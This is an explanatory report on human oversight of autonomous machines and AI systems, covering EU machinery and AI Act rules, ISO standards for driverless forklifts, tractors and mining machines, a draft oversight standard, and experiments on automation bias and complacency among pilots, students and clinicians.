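The regulation does not specify who corrects a machine that has learned something dangerous. The supervisor's permitted orders do not include changing software, so a technician or the manufacturer would presumably do it. Making such a correction is closer to reviewing the machine's work afterwards than to watching it. The recorded data would help with that review, but the regulation requires them only so that a manufacturer can show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies.

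Another clause could help the supervisor more directly by requiring designers, where relevant, to adapt a self-evolving machine to communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". A message that the tractor will turn left at the hedge gives the supervisor a chance to notice a bad plan before the tractor carries it out, whereas an alert arrives only once something seems wrong. The supervisor still has to read the message, though, and a routine-looking plan does not prompt them to do so.

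Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. But CEMA explains that an independent body must check any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a detector that a manufacturer trains once and never updates. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group noted a "wide variety of positions" when discussing AI-powered safety functions. The European Commission must bring the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

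### The human's role in three ISO standards

Manufacturers can also use more specialised standards. ISO 3691-4 (*Industrial trucks*, 2023) covers driverless forklifts and similar vehicles. ISO 18497-1 (*Agricultural machinery and tractors*, 2024) sets out design principles for farm machines. ISO 17757 (2019) covers earth-moving and mining machines. All three define autonomous operation by what the machine does not need from a person.

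| Standard | What autonomous operation means | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | The truck needs no operator intervention | Start or enable automatic operation, ride on the truck, or switch to manual mode |
| ISO 17757:2019 | The machine performs its safety-critical and work functions without operator interaction | Give the machine a destination |
| ISO 18497-1:2024 | The machine performs the functions for its task without operator interaction | Prepare, configure and program the machine |

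The standard for driverless trucks gives the operator a smaller role than an ordinary forklift driver has. ISO took its definition of an operator from the standard for ordinary forklifts but removed the words "responsible for the movement and load handling". The remaining definition describes a trained person with permission to operate the truck.

The truck relies on sensors, brakes and control of the space around it instead of that person's attention. ANSI explains that the brakes must be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people, and must engage automatically if the truck loses control of its speed or steering. The standard also distinguishes confined zones, meant to keep everyone out, from restricted zones, meant to keep out only unauthorised people. It does not cover trucks for public areas. A revision is under way, according to the Institute for Standardization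 of Serbia.

The farm standard is stricter than EU law about what counts as working autonomously rather than with a person's help. Under the ISO definition, operator interaction includes starting or stopping a function and giving the machine information to handle an exception. A tractor that needs a farmer to confirm whether the shape ahead is a bush is therefore not working autonomously at that moment. The Machinery Regulation only requires that the machine's essential safety functions work without permanent interaction, so the same tractor could still count as autonomous mobile machinery.

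ISO also chose not to use the six levels of automation that engineers apply to cars, because one farm machine can combine many functions. For example, a tractor might steer itself while the farmer controls the height of the plough. ISO therefore uses "autonomous" to describe a combination of functions and modes, and states that the term does not refer to a level or category of machine.

In mining, much of the protection comes from controlling who may enter. ISO 17757 provides for an autonomous operating zone, a designated area where machines may run without an operator, and calls for the mine to control access to it. A mining company can do this because it owns the roads and trains the people who use them. A farmer can't control who uses a public footpath across a field, so a walker's safety there depends much more on the tractor's detector.

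## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the draft standard that would implement it

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, relies on a person to notice when a high-risk AI system goes wrong and to correct it. The Machinery Regulation, by contrast, gives the supervisor of a driverless tractor almost nothing to do when there are only seconds to prevent an accident.

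An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, if the law requires an outside body to check that product. The second is to serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or identifying people from their faces. The Act calls the company that puts the system on the market the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

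### What the overseer must be able to do

Suppose a surgical robot plans a cut from a scan of a patient's knee and then makes the cut. The manufacturer is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and the surgeon is the overseer. The left column below condenses the fourth paragraph of the European Commission's online edition of *Article 14*, which includes the 2026 amendments.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the surgeon |
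|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the software does badly on knees with old metal implants, and notice if the arm leaves its path |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a tidy plan on a screen is easy to accept unchecked |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a green outline means "safe to cut" or only "bone detected" |
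| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Change the plan, or cut by hand |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Press a button that stops the blade while the arm holds its position |

These duties fall on the provider, who must design the robot so that a surgeon can do all this "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider does not have to show how often surgeons catch a bad plan. The article's first paragraph does require that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which an authority might interpret as a demand for evidence. But the article sets no required detection rate or response time, whereas a robot's laser scanner has to meet a limit on dangerous failures per hour.

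The duty on automation bias is especially weak. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, and a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course might be enough to comply. In the experiments described in the next section, awareness and training did little by themselves to reduce over-reliance.

The power to reverse an output suits decisions on paper, such as a refusal of benefits, better than it suits robots, because a physical action such as a surgical cut cannot be reversed. With a robot, the overseer has to act before the movement starts or within seconds of it.

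Oversight under Article 14 is mainly for risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", such as the Act's rules on accuracy and robustness. As in the machine-safety standard ISO 12100, the person deals with risks that better design has not removed. But a warning sign on a machine warns workers of a hazard that an engineer has already identified, while the overseer under Article 14 has to find mistakes that the provider may not have foreseen.

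The provider must identify the oversight measures before the sale. It can build them into the system, assign them to the deployer, or do both. For example, the maker of the surgical robot could program a pause before each cut and instruct hospitals to have a second surgeon review each plan.

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, lists further duties for deployers, including suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

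### Which robots the article still covers

Until July 2026, the machinery law was in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so Article 14 would have applied directly to high-risk AI in factory robots and driverless forklifts. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, moved machinery to Section B. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the text of that law, leaves only a few of the Act's articles in force for high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them.

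The European Commission must write the matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. It will do so through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

| Robot | Legal route | When human oversight duties reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Medical-device law, Section A | Directly, from August 2, 2028 |
| Toy robot with a high-risk safety component | Toy-safety law, Section A | Directly, from August 2, 2028 |
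| Patrol robot that identifies passers-by from their faces, where this is legal | Annex III | Directly, from December 2, 2027 |
| Factory robot, driverless forklift or mining truck | Machinery Regulation, Section B | Through delegated acts, due to apply by August 2, 2028 |
| Robotaxi | Vehicle-approval law, in Section B from the start | When the Commission takes them into account in new vehicle rules |

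The patrol robot stays under the Act because the exemption covers only AI that is high-risk as part of a product. If a robot's software also serves a purpose listed in Annex III, moving machinery to Section B does not exempt that use. The same should hold for a warehouse system that assigns jobs to forklifts and workers, if it chooses workers by their past behaviour.

For the patrol robot, Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. If each person misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one in a hundred. But both compare the same two faces, and a close resemblance that fools one is likely to fool the other, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

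For machinery, the duties of deployers may not carry over after the move. The delegated acts must reflect the Act's technical requirements, which include Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list omits Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. The Machinery Regulation might therefore require a robot maker to design for a competent overseer without requiring the factory to employ one. General workplace-safety law still obliges employers to train people who use machines, but it wasn't written to address automation bias.

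The Omnibus also softened the duty to teach staff about AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee "any specific level" in any individual. Read literally, the exemption for Section B means that this duty covers a forklift's low-risk AI features, such as one that saves battery power, but not a high-risk system that detects pedestrians.

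### The case for the change and the trade unions' objection

Lawmakers moved machinery because two laws might otherwise have covered the same detector. According to EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, a manufacturer in principle no longer needs separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component and the whole machine. The law firm Cooley likewise describes the change as an end to "dual compliance".

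Article 14 calls for an overseer who can override the system, whereas the Machinery Regulation allows a supervisor to give only a few orders. A single text could settle which rule prevails, which is a further argument for having one. It would preferably not let a supervisor override a stop that protects someone.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) set out its objection in the online magazine Social Europe. Its example is a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. Nobody can find out afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. ETUC argues that:

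- safeguards for such systems will be in limbo until the delegated acts apply, and may come back weaker;
- manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but a standard cannot create a protection that the law lacks;
- the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, so the move was unnecessary.

The last point is strong, and the Omnibus itself supports it. One recital lists three articles of the Act that let companies combine their AI checks with existing ones. For products that stay in Section A, the Omnibus also lets the Commission waive individual AI Act requirements where the law that already covers the product protects people equally well. Lawmakers could have taken the same approach to machinery.

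The complaint about limbo is weaker. The high-risk rules had not yet started to apply to machinery, and the Omnibus postponed them to August 2, 2028 for Section A products too. If the Commission meets its deadline, factory robots will get their rules no later than surgical robots, but the Commission may miss it. Parliament and Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by two more, so the Commission should adopt the text by about the start of April 2028. If it is late, Article 14 will not apply in the meantime.

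ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems like the forklift's brake. The definition lawmakers adopted covers the brake because its purpose is to prevent a collision. It also covers any component whose failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose.

The requirement for an outside check could exclude more systems. The Machinery Regulation requires this check for self-evolving safety systems, which may not include a detector that a manufacturer trains only once. In that case, the forklift's AI may not be high-risk at all, and the delegated acts would not cover it either.

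### What the draft standard covers

A standard could turn the general wording of Article 14 into requirements a manufacturer can test. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have drafted one, prEN 18229-3. If the Commission lists the final version, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply, as robot makers are when they follow ISO 10218. Robot makers could use it too, because the Omnibus lets them rely on listed AI Act standards until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI.

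In February 2026 human oversight was still one part of a broader draft that also covered logging and transparency, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). It has since become a separate draft, which DIN, the German standards institute, published on August 7 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with comments open until October 7. The draft costs at least €105.20, but its table of contents is free and lists the topics of the clauses without their requirements.

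One clause covers the "reaction timeframe". To see why it matters, suppose the surgical robot's blade advances at 5 millimetres per second, and a mistake in the plan will take it into a tendon 4 millimetres beyond the bone. Once the blade leaves the bone, the surgeon has 0.8 seconds to stop it, which is barely enough for someone ready to press a button. A surgeon taken by surprise would need about 1.5 seconds, during which the blade would travel 7.5 millimetres. Close attention during the cut therefore won't reliably save the tendon. Either the surgeon has to find the mistake in the plan beforehand, or the robot needs a hard limit on the blade's depth.

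Another clause is titled "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The drafters evidently recognise that in some systems nobody can intervene in time, a case that Article 14 doesn't mention. The clause's actual requirement matters for fast robots. Merely documenting why intervention is impossible would protect nobody, whereas requiring an independent safeguard would bring the standard close to machine-safety practice.

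The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The first is reviewing a machine's work, and the other two are watching it with or without alerts. The list doesn't include approval in advance, the job that would help the surgeon most. The nearest clause applies only to remote biometric identification and requires the provider to address the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". Other clauses may still cover approval, such as the one on disregarding an output.

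Other clauses deal with overload and conflict, the review of oversight assignments, and limits on the residual risk that may be left to the deployer's measures. Article 14 allows a provider to rely on deployers' measures alone, so such a limit could prevent a manufacturer from leaving the hospital's staff to manage a serious hazard.

The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one about awareness and one about testing. The testing clause goes beyond the wording of Article 14. But the two clauses together take up less than a page of the 29-page draft, while those on biometric identification are spread over three pages.

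Besides its clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, the draft has one on the transition to a safe state. According to DIN, the standard is not specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It is therefore unlikely to define a safe state for a particular robot. To define one for a humanoid in mid-step, the manufacturer would still need robot standards, and the relevant one is unfinished.

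The first published version of the oversight standard may not reflect all the comments on the draft. To speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that can let a draft skip the final vote if it passes the public enquiry. Comments then wait for the next version. If this applies to the oversight standard, weaknesses that reviewers found in 2026 could remain in the text that manufacturers use first. The draft isn't guaranteed to pass, however. A companion draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and got too few votes in its enquiry, which closed in January 2026.

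Outsiders can hardly follow this work because the projects are confidential. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

A separate international document, ISO/IEC 42105, will guide organisations of all types on human oversight throughout the life of an AI system. ISO/IEC (2025) opened a ballot on the draft on November 24, 2025, and ETUC gave February 19, 2026 as the closing date. Because the document is only guidance, a company could follow it without meeting any particular level of performance.

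The new document extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. TS 8200 covers whether a person can observe and change the system's state, and the handover of control from machine to person. It treats the handover as a process that has drawbacks and can go wrong. For a robot, one drawback is the distance it travels before the person is really in control.

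### Testing overseers with deliberate errors

In non-binding guidance, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends testing for automation bias with a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In one example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training.

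This is a better check than a questionnaire about automation bias because it measures what people do. But an overseer has to catch many errors to be shown to be reliable. A hospital would need to see a surgeon catch 29 bad plans in a row to be 95% confident that the surgeon misses fewer than one in ten, and 299 in a row to be as confident that the surgeon misses fewer than one in a hundred.

A test with that many errors also differs from the job, where errors can be rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered images missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An overseer who does well in a morning's test full of forced errors may therefore do much worse after months in which the robot has made none.

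Airports reduce this problem by testing X-ray screeners during live shifts. The software adds a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. AESIA rules out forced errors in live use because they could cause a real error. That is sensible for an insulin dose that a patient might inject. With a robot, a provider could show a fake alert on the supervisor's screen without sending any command to the machine, although a supervisor dealing with the fake alert might miss a real one.

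AESIA also usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions to approve. It advises against a human on the loop, by which it means someone who can reverse an action after the system has taken it. The guide's two worked examples, insulin doses and welfare payments, leave time for approval, but a forklift's steering corrections happen too quickly for a person to approve each one.

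### Whether people can do the job

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, published in 2022 by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, is the best-known case against such rules. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight the policies assign to them, since experiments show that they often follow bad advice and override good advice. He concluded that the policies give false reassurance, make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, and shift the blame for the algorithms' mistakes to front-line staff.

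Green would put the burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would review both before the agency could go ahead.

The first step of the argument is well supported for the kind of decision Green studied, such as a judge reading a risk score. Oversight can still be useful as an extra safeguard, even if a person who catches only half of a robot's bad plans shouldn't be the main one. The second step is harder to test, because nobody knows which algorithms agencies would have rejected if no human had been available to oversee them. For robots, the argument applies most directly when a manufacturer cites the overseer to justify accepting a hazard that a guard or sensor could have removed.

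*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz and colleagues, 2024) gives a more hopeful account than Green's. It defines four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. An employer or regulator can check whether a particular overseer meets them, so Green's general claim can be tested job by job.

| Condition | For the surgeon | Related clauses in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|---|
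| Enough causal power over the system and its effects | Can stop the blade before it does harm, and has the authority to cancel the cut | Reaction timeframe; disregard, override and reverse; transition to a safe state |
| Suitable knowledge of the situation | Can see the scan and the plan, and understands both | Interpretation of outputs; training material; alerts |
| Self-control | Is alert enough to act on their own judgment | Overload and conflict; automation bias |
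| Fitting intentions for the role | Cares more about a safe cut than about finishing the day's list on time | None by title |

Judged by its contents, the draft is strongest on causal power. If the clause on reaction time requires providers to compare the time a person needs to react with the time the hazard allows, it would rule out many of the jobs that Green rightly calls impossible.

It only partly covers knowledge. Training and clear displays help a surgeon understand the plan on the screen, but the display may look normal even when the software has misclassified scar tissue as bone with high confidence. The surgeon also needs an independent source of information, such as the original scan, and enough time to consult it.

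An operator's self-control and intentions depend largely on the employer, who sets the shifts, the targets and the consequences of stopping a machine for a false alarm. A standard written mainly for providers has little influence over these working conditions. For example, a manufacturer can supply a stop button that works to a warehouse where workers lose a bonus whenever they press it.

The testing clause comes closest to requiring the evidence Green asks for. It would address much of the criticism if it set a pass mark, made errors as rare in the test as they are in real use, and required a provider to redesign the system when competent people failed. Green's objection still holds if the clause only requires a provider to run a test and file the result.

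## Experiments in simulated cockpits and control rooms

Much of the evidence that people over-rely on machines comes from flight simulators. In the early 1990s, as computers took over more of the work in airliners, psychologists began giving students and airline pilots automated aids that failed at chosen moments. The aids were far simpler than a robot's software, but the experiments measured how often a person catches the machine's mistakes, and Article 14 sets no standard for that.

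### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first measurements of complacency in 1993. Their 24 volunteers steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick, managed its fuel and monitored its engine gauges. An automated system handled most engine faults, and the volunteers had to step in when it missed one. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults.

For some volunteers, the system caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between these two levels. A large difference between the groups emerged after about 20 minutes. Overall, volunteers with constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults that the system missed, compared with 82% for those with varying reliability. Within the constant group, volunteers whose system missed seven faults per block monitored it about as poorly as those whose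 system missed two.

In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly every failure. The joystick and fuel tasks had therefore probably distracted them in the first. This is encouraging for a supervisor with one screen and no other duties, but even the better system in the experiment failed twice every ten minutes, while the supervisor of a good robot may wait weeks for a failure.

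Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained in 1983 why such long waits are a problem. Her short paper "Ironies of Automation" starts from the engineer's view that operators are unreliable and that a machine should replace them. The engineer then leaves the operator with whatever nobody knew how to automate, and with the job of watching a machine that works better than they do. Bainbridge described several ways in which this goes wrong:

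- **Attention.** Even a motivated person cannot watch something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
- **Skill.** An operator who rarely controls the process by hand gets worse at it. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than routine work.
- **Hidden faults.** An automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault until it reaches its limits. The operator sees normal readings for a long time and then inherits a process that is already hard to save.

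All three get worse as the machine improves, because a machine that seldom fails gives its operator less practice and fewer reasons to look. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) made the same point about airliners, whose computers had become so reliable that a pilot watching for deviations faced "a classic vigilance task", a long watch for rare events that people do badly.

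### Missed events and false warnings

Complacency experiments measure what people overlook, and *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) also tested whether professionals would act on a false alarm. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed to carry out a command, such as a change of altitude. The 25 airline pilots in the study, all used to cockpits with computer displays, missed about 55% of these failures.

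The computer also displayed a false engine-fire warning, while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who got the warning shut the engine down. In a questionnaire, the same pilots said such a message alone would not be enough to confirm a fire. About two-thirds later remembered at least one supporting sign of fire that the simulator had never shown. Investigators should therefore be careful about relying on an operator's account of what they checked.

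Every pilot in this study had the automated warning, so it can't show how many would have made the same mistake without one. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani, about 75% of crews with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews using paper.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a larger comparison that she, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at points along the route and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

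Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events among the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | No instructions given |
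| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that this gap should set off "alarm bells" about modern cockpits. But the aid reduced mistakes overall, from about 16 to 11 in every 100 events. More than half of the remaining mistakes came from the 12 events on which the aid had failed.

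The 3% figure makes the unaided students look slightly more accurate than they were, because any response to the six unannounced events counted as noticing, even pressing the wrong button. Only a correct response counted on the 88 routine events.

On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still relied on it too much, which supports the distinction between overtrust and overreliance. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and miss more events (0.44).

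### Training, accountability and a second person

Skitka's group tested an obvious remedy, adding a second checker, with 144 students. Of these, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. The "pilot" pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" also did multiplication problems to simulate other duties.

Pairs did no better than individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people missed events independently at that rate, and either could alert the other, a pair would miss only about 0.6. Perhaps each partner relied on the other as well as on the aid, or the multiplication left the co-pilot too little time to look. A parallel experiment with professional two-pilot crews also found automation bias, but it had no single pilots for comparison.

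Skitka tested three kinds of training and an on-screen reminder in the same experiment:

| Measure | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Effect on missed events |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they can check the aid | 3.84 | Baseline |
| Telling people that they must check every instruction | 3.31, not clearly better | None found |
| Explaining both types of error and how to prevent them, and requiring checks | 2.59 | None found |
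| Showing the word "Verify" with each instruction | No effect found | None found |

The results for the third type of training are the best support in these experiments for the AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. Participants who received it followed a third fewer wrong instructions. But they still followed 43% of them, a few minutes after a researcher had explained the problem, and they missed just as many unannounced events. The effect of training might also wear off over months of routine work, but the experiment was too short to test this.

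People may learn more from seeing the machine fail. Elin Bahner and colleagues in Berlin tested this in 2008 using a simulated control room for a spacecraft's life-support system, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but their checks were often still incomplete. This supports including deliberate errors in training, as Spain's AI agency recommends, though the errors alone are not a complete solution.

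Evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This correlation does not prove that feeling accountable helped, since more careful pilots may simply feel more responsible.

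In a later experiment with students, Skitka and colleagues found that the effect of accountability depended on what people were accountable for. Those who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Professional pilots may already feel accountable, so an extra instruction from a researcher changes little. This suggests that a form naming a warehouse supervisor as responsible for safety will probably not make them check much more if they answer mainly for the number of pallets moved.

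The design of the aid can also help. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reviewed experiments in medicine, aviation and other fields. Some found that people relied on an aid more appropriately when it showed an up-to-date confidence level with each piece of advice, or reported a state instead of recommending an action. A forklift might display "object in aisle, 60% sure" and let the worker decide. Such a display still depends on the software detecting when its output is uncertain.

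### What the reviews found

In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with monitoring, and practice alone does not remove it. Automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevents it. The review is the standard reference for the claim that more skilled operators will not solve the problem, though the training result above shows that some measures reduce it.

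Goddard pooled experiments on computer advice to clinicians and found that wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26% more likely than no advice (a risk ratio of 1.26). The published version of the review gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.44. If doctors working alone get 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25. In four studies, people abandoned a correct answer for the computer's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Few of the medical studies stated how often their system was right, so it is hard to say how the effect depends on reliability.

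These figures are much lower than the rate among the airline pilots, all of whom shut down the engine. The clinicians, however, could usually work out an answer themselves before or after seeing the advice, and they were not also flying an aircraft. The rate of automation bias varies between jobs, so a robot maker cannot take one from the literature and put it in a safety case.

Automation that does more of the work leaves people less prepared for its failures, at least in the laboratory. Researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, from aids that only organise information to systems that choose and carry out an action. More automation was associated with better performance while everything worked (average rank correlation 0.51), but with worse performance when the automation failed and the person had to take over (−0.34).

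The trade-off was much stronger in the six experiments comparing aids that inform a decision with aids that select an action, with correlations of 0.68 and −0.90. Choosing the action oneself probably keeps a person familiar with the situation, so a forklift supervisor who picks a route from a map may take over better than one who approves a route the software has picked. But these correlations come from only a few experiments, and they show the direction of an effect, not how many mistakes people made.

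Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should study them directly instead of extrapolating from simple tasks. In their experiments with licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator, they did not find the expected trade-off. Most of the 18 pooled experiments used students. The objection is a good reason to test the correlations in a mine or a port before applying them there, but it doesn't show that experienced operators catch rare failures.

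### What newer experiments add

Some of the largest effects on experts come from medicine. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

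So experience helped, but even the best group got most of these mammograms wrong. The test was unrealistic in two ways, since an error rate of 12 in 40 images would be too high for a commercial product and the radiologists knew they were in an experiment. The study still makes it hard to attribute overreliance to distraction alone, because the radiologists' only task was to look at the images.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, separated two behaviours that the word "reliance" often covers. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Some aids tended to miss conflicts and others to raise false alarms, and the researchers made both types of error equally noticeable. Participants lost about the same amount of trust in either case, but they adjusted their behaviour differently:

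- With an aid that missed conflicts, people were more likely to act when it raised an alarm.
- With an aid that raised false alarms, people were more likely to depend on its silence as a sign that all was well.

The second pattern makes a driverless tractor's false alerts more harmful, because the supervisor may also look less when there are no alerts. A questionnaire about trust would not reveal this, since trust fell equally for both aids.

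Every event in these experiments has a clear right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of judgment, which makes overreliance harder to measure. A robot's plan can likewise have nine sensible steps and one dangerous one, and an overseer can correct a harmless detail and then approve the plan without noticing the dangerous step.

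### Errors that get past both machine and human

If people check better machines less, it might seem that improving the machine achieves nothing. A simple formula shows why it usually does:

```
errors that get through = machine's error rate × share of those errors the human misses
```

In the 1999 experiment, the aid failed to announce 6% of events and the students missed 41% of those, so both missed about 2.4% of all events. If the students had stayed as alert as those who worked without an aid, both would have missed only about 0.2%.

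The table applies the formula to three imaginary forklifts, each making 10,000 moves. The shares the supervisor misses are assumptions.

| | Older forklift | Better forklift | Best forklift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Errors the machine makes | 1,000 | 300 | 10 |
| Share the supervisor misses | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Errors the supervisor catches | 800 | 150 | 1 |
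| Errors that get through | 200 | 150 | 9 |

Fewer errors go uncaught with the better forklift, even though its supervisor misses a much larger share of them. Any forklift that makes fewer than 200 errors would leave fewer uncaught than the older one, even if its supervisor caught none of them.

But an engineer who measured the supervisor on the older forklift, and assumed they would still miss only 20% of errors on the better one, would expect 60 errors to get through instead of 150. Multiplying the new machine's error rate by the miss rate measured on the old machine is probably the most common way to overestimate human oversight. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 study of computer support for prescribing, similarly warns that although more accurate software may reduce the overall error rate, clinicians will be less able to detect the errors that remain.

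The total can also rise if a company uses the forklift more because it is better. With twice as many moves, 300 errors would get through, 50% more than with the older machine. The formula also counts all errors equally. If the improvement mostly prevents dropped boxes but not the rare failure to detect a person, injuries may fall much less than errors.

The formula also leaves out the correct moves that a supervisor wrongly overrules. If they overrule 1% of correct moves, they stop 90 correct moves and catch 800 errors with the older forklift, but stop about 100 and catch one error with the best one. For a forklift that is often acceptable, since wrongly stopping a move usually only causes a delay. It is much worse when the person replaces the machine's action with their own, such as when a surgeon overrides a correct plan and cuts elsewhere.

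### Whether it is reasonable not to check

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to complacency research on the grounds that a supervisor who rarely looks at a machine that rarely fails may be using their time sensibly. Someone with several displays to watch should look most often at those most likely to need attention, so even a perfectly rational observer would seldom look at a very reliable machine and would miss some of its failures. A missed failure shows complacency only if the person looked less often than the best possible strategy required, and the early experiments had not worked out what that strategy was.

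As a rough example, suppose checking one of the forklift's moves takes 10 seconds and a wrong move takes half an hour to sort out. Checking saves time only if the forklift is wrong more than once in 180 moves. If it is wrong once in 1,000, skipping the check saves 10 seconds per move and loses an average of 1.8 seconds to errors.

The answer changes if a wrong move can hurt somebody. An employer willing to spend 1,000 hours of work to avoid an injury should want a 10-second check whenever the chance of injury exceeds 1 in 360,000. But the worker who skips the check saves the time, while a colleague suffers any injury. So skipping checks may be rational for a worker under pressure and still be a bad way to run the warehouse.

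Moray and Inagaki's argument explains several of the findings well. Participants in the 1993 study needed time to learn how their automation behaved, which fits the decline after about 20 minutes. They had good reason to keep checking the automation when its reliability kept changing, and when the gauges were their only task, checking them took no time from other work. Mistakes also had little consequence for the students in the later experiments, so a modest effort may have been reasonable.

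The objection explains other results less well. A rational observer should check a system that misses seven faults every ten minutes much more than one that misses two, but the volunteers in 1993 did not. Skitka's students thought the aid was wrong in nearly a fifth of its instructions and knew the gauges were always right. When an instruction named a gauge, they could have checked it with one glance, but they still followed most of the wrong instructions. Even a glance may have hurt their performance with the joystick, so this result is evidence against the objection but does not refute it.

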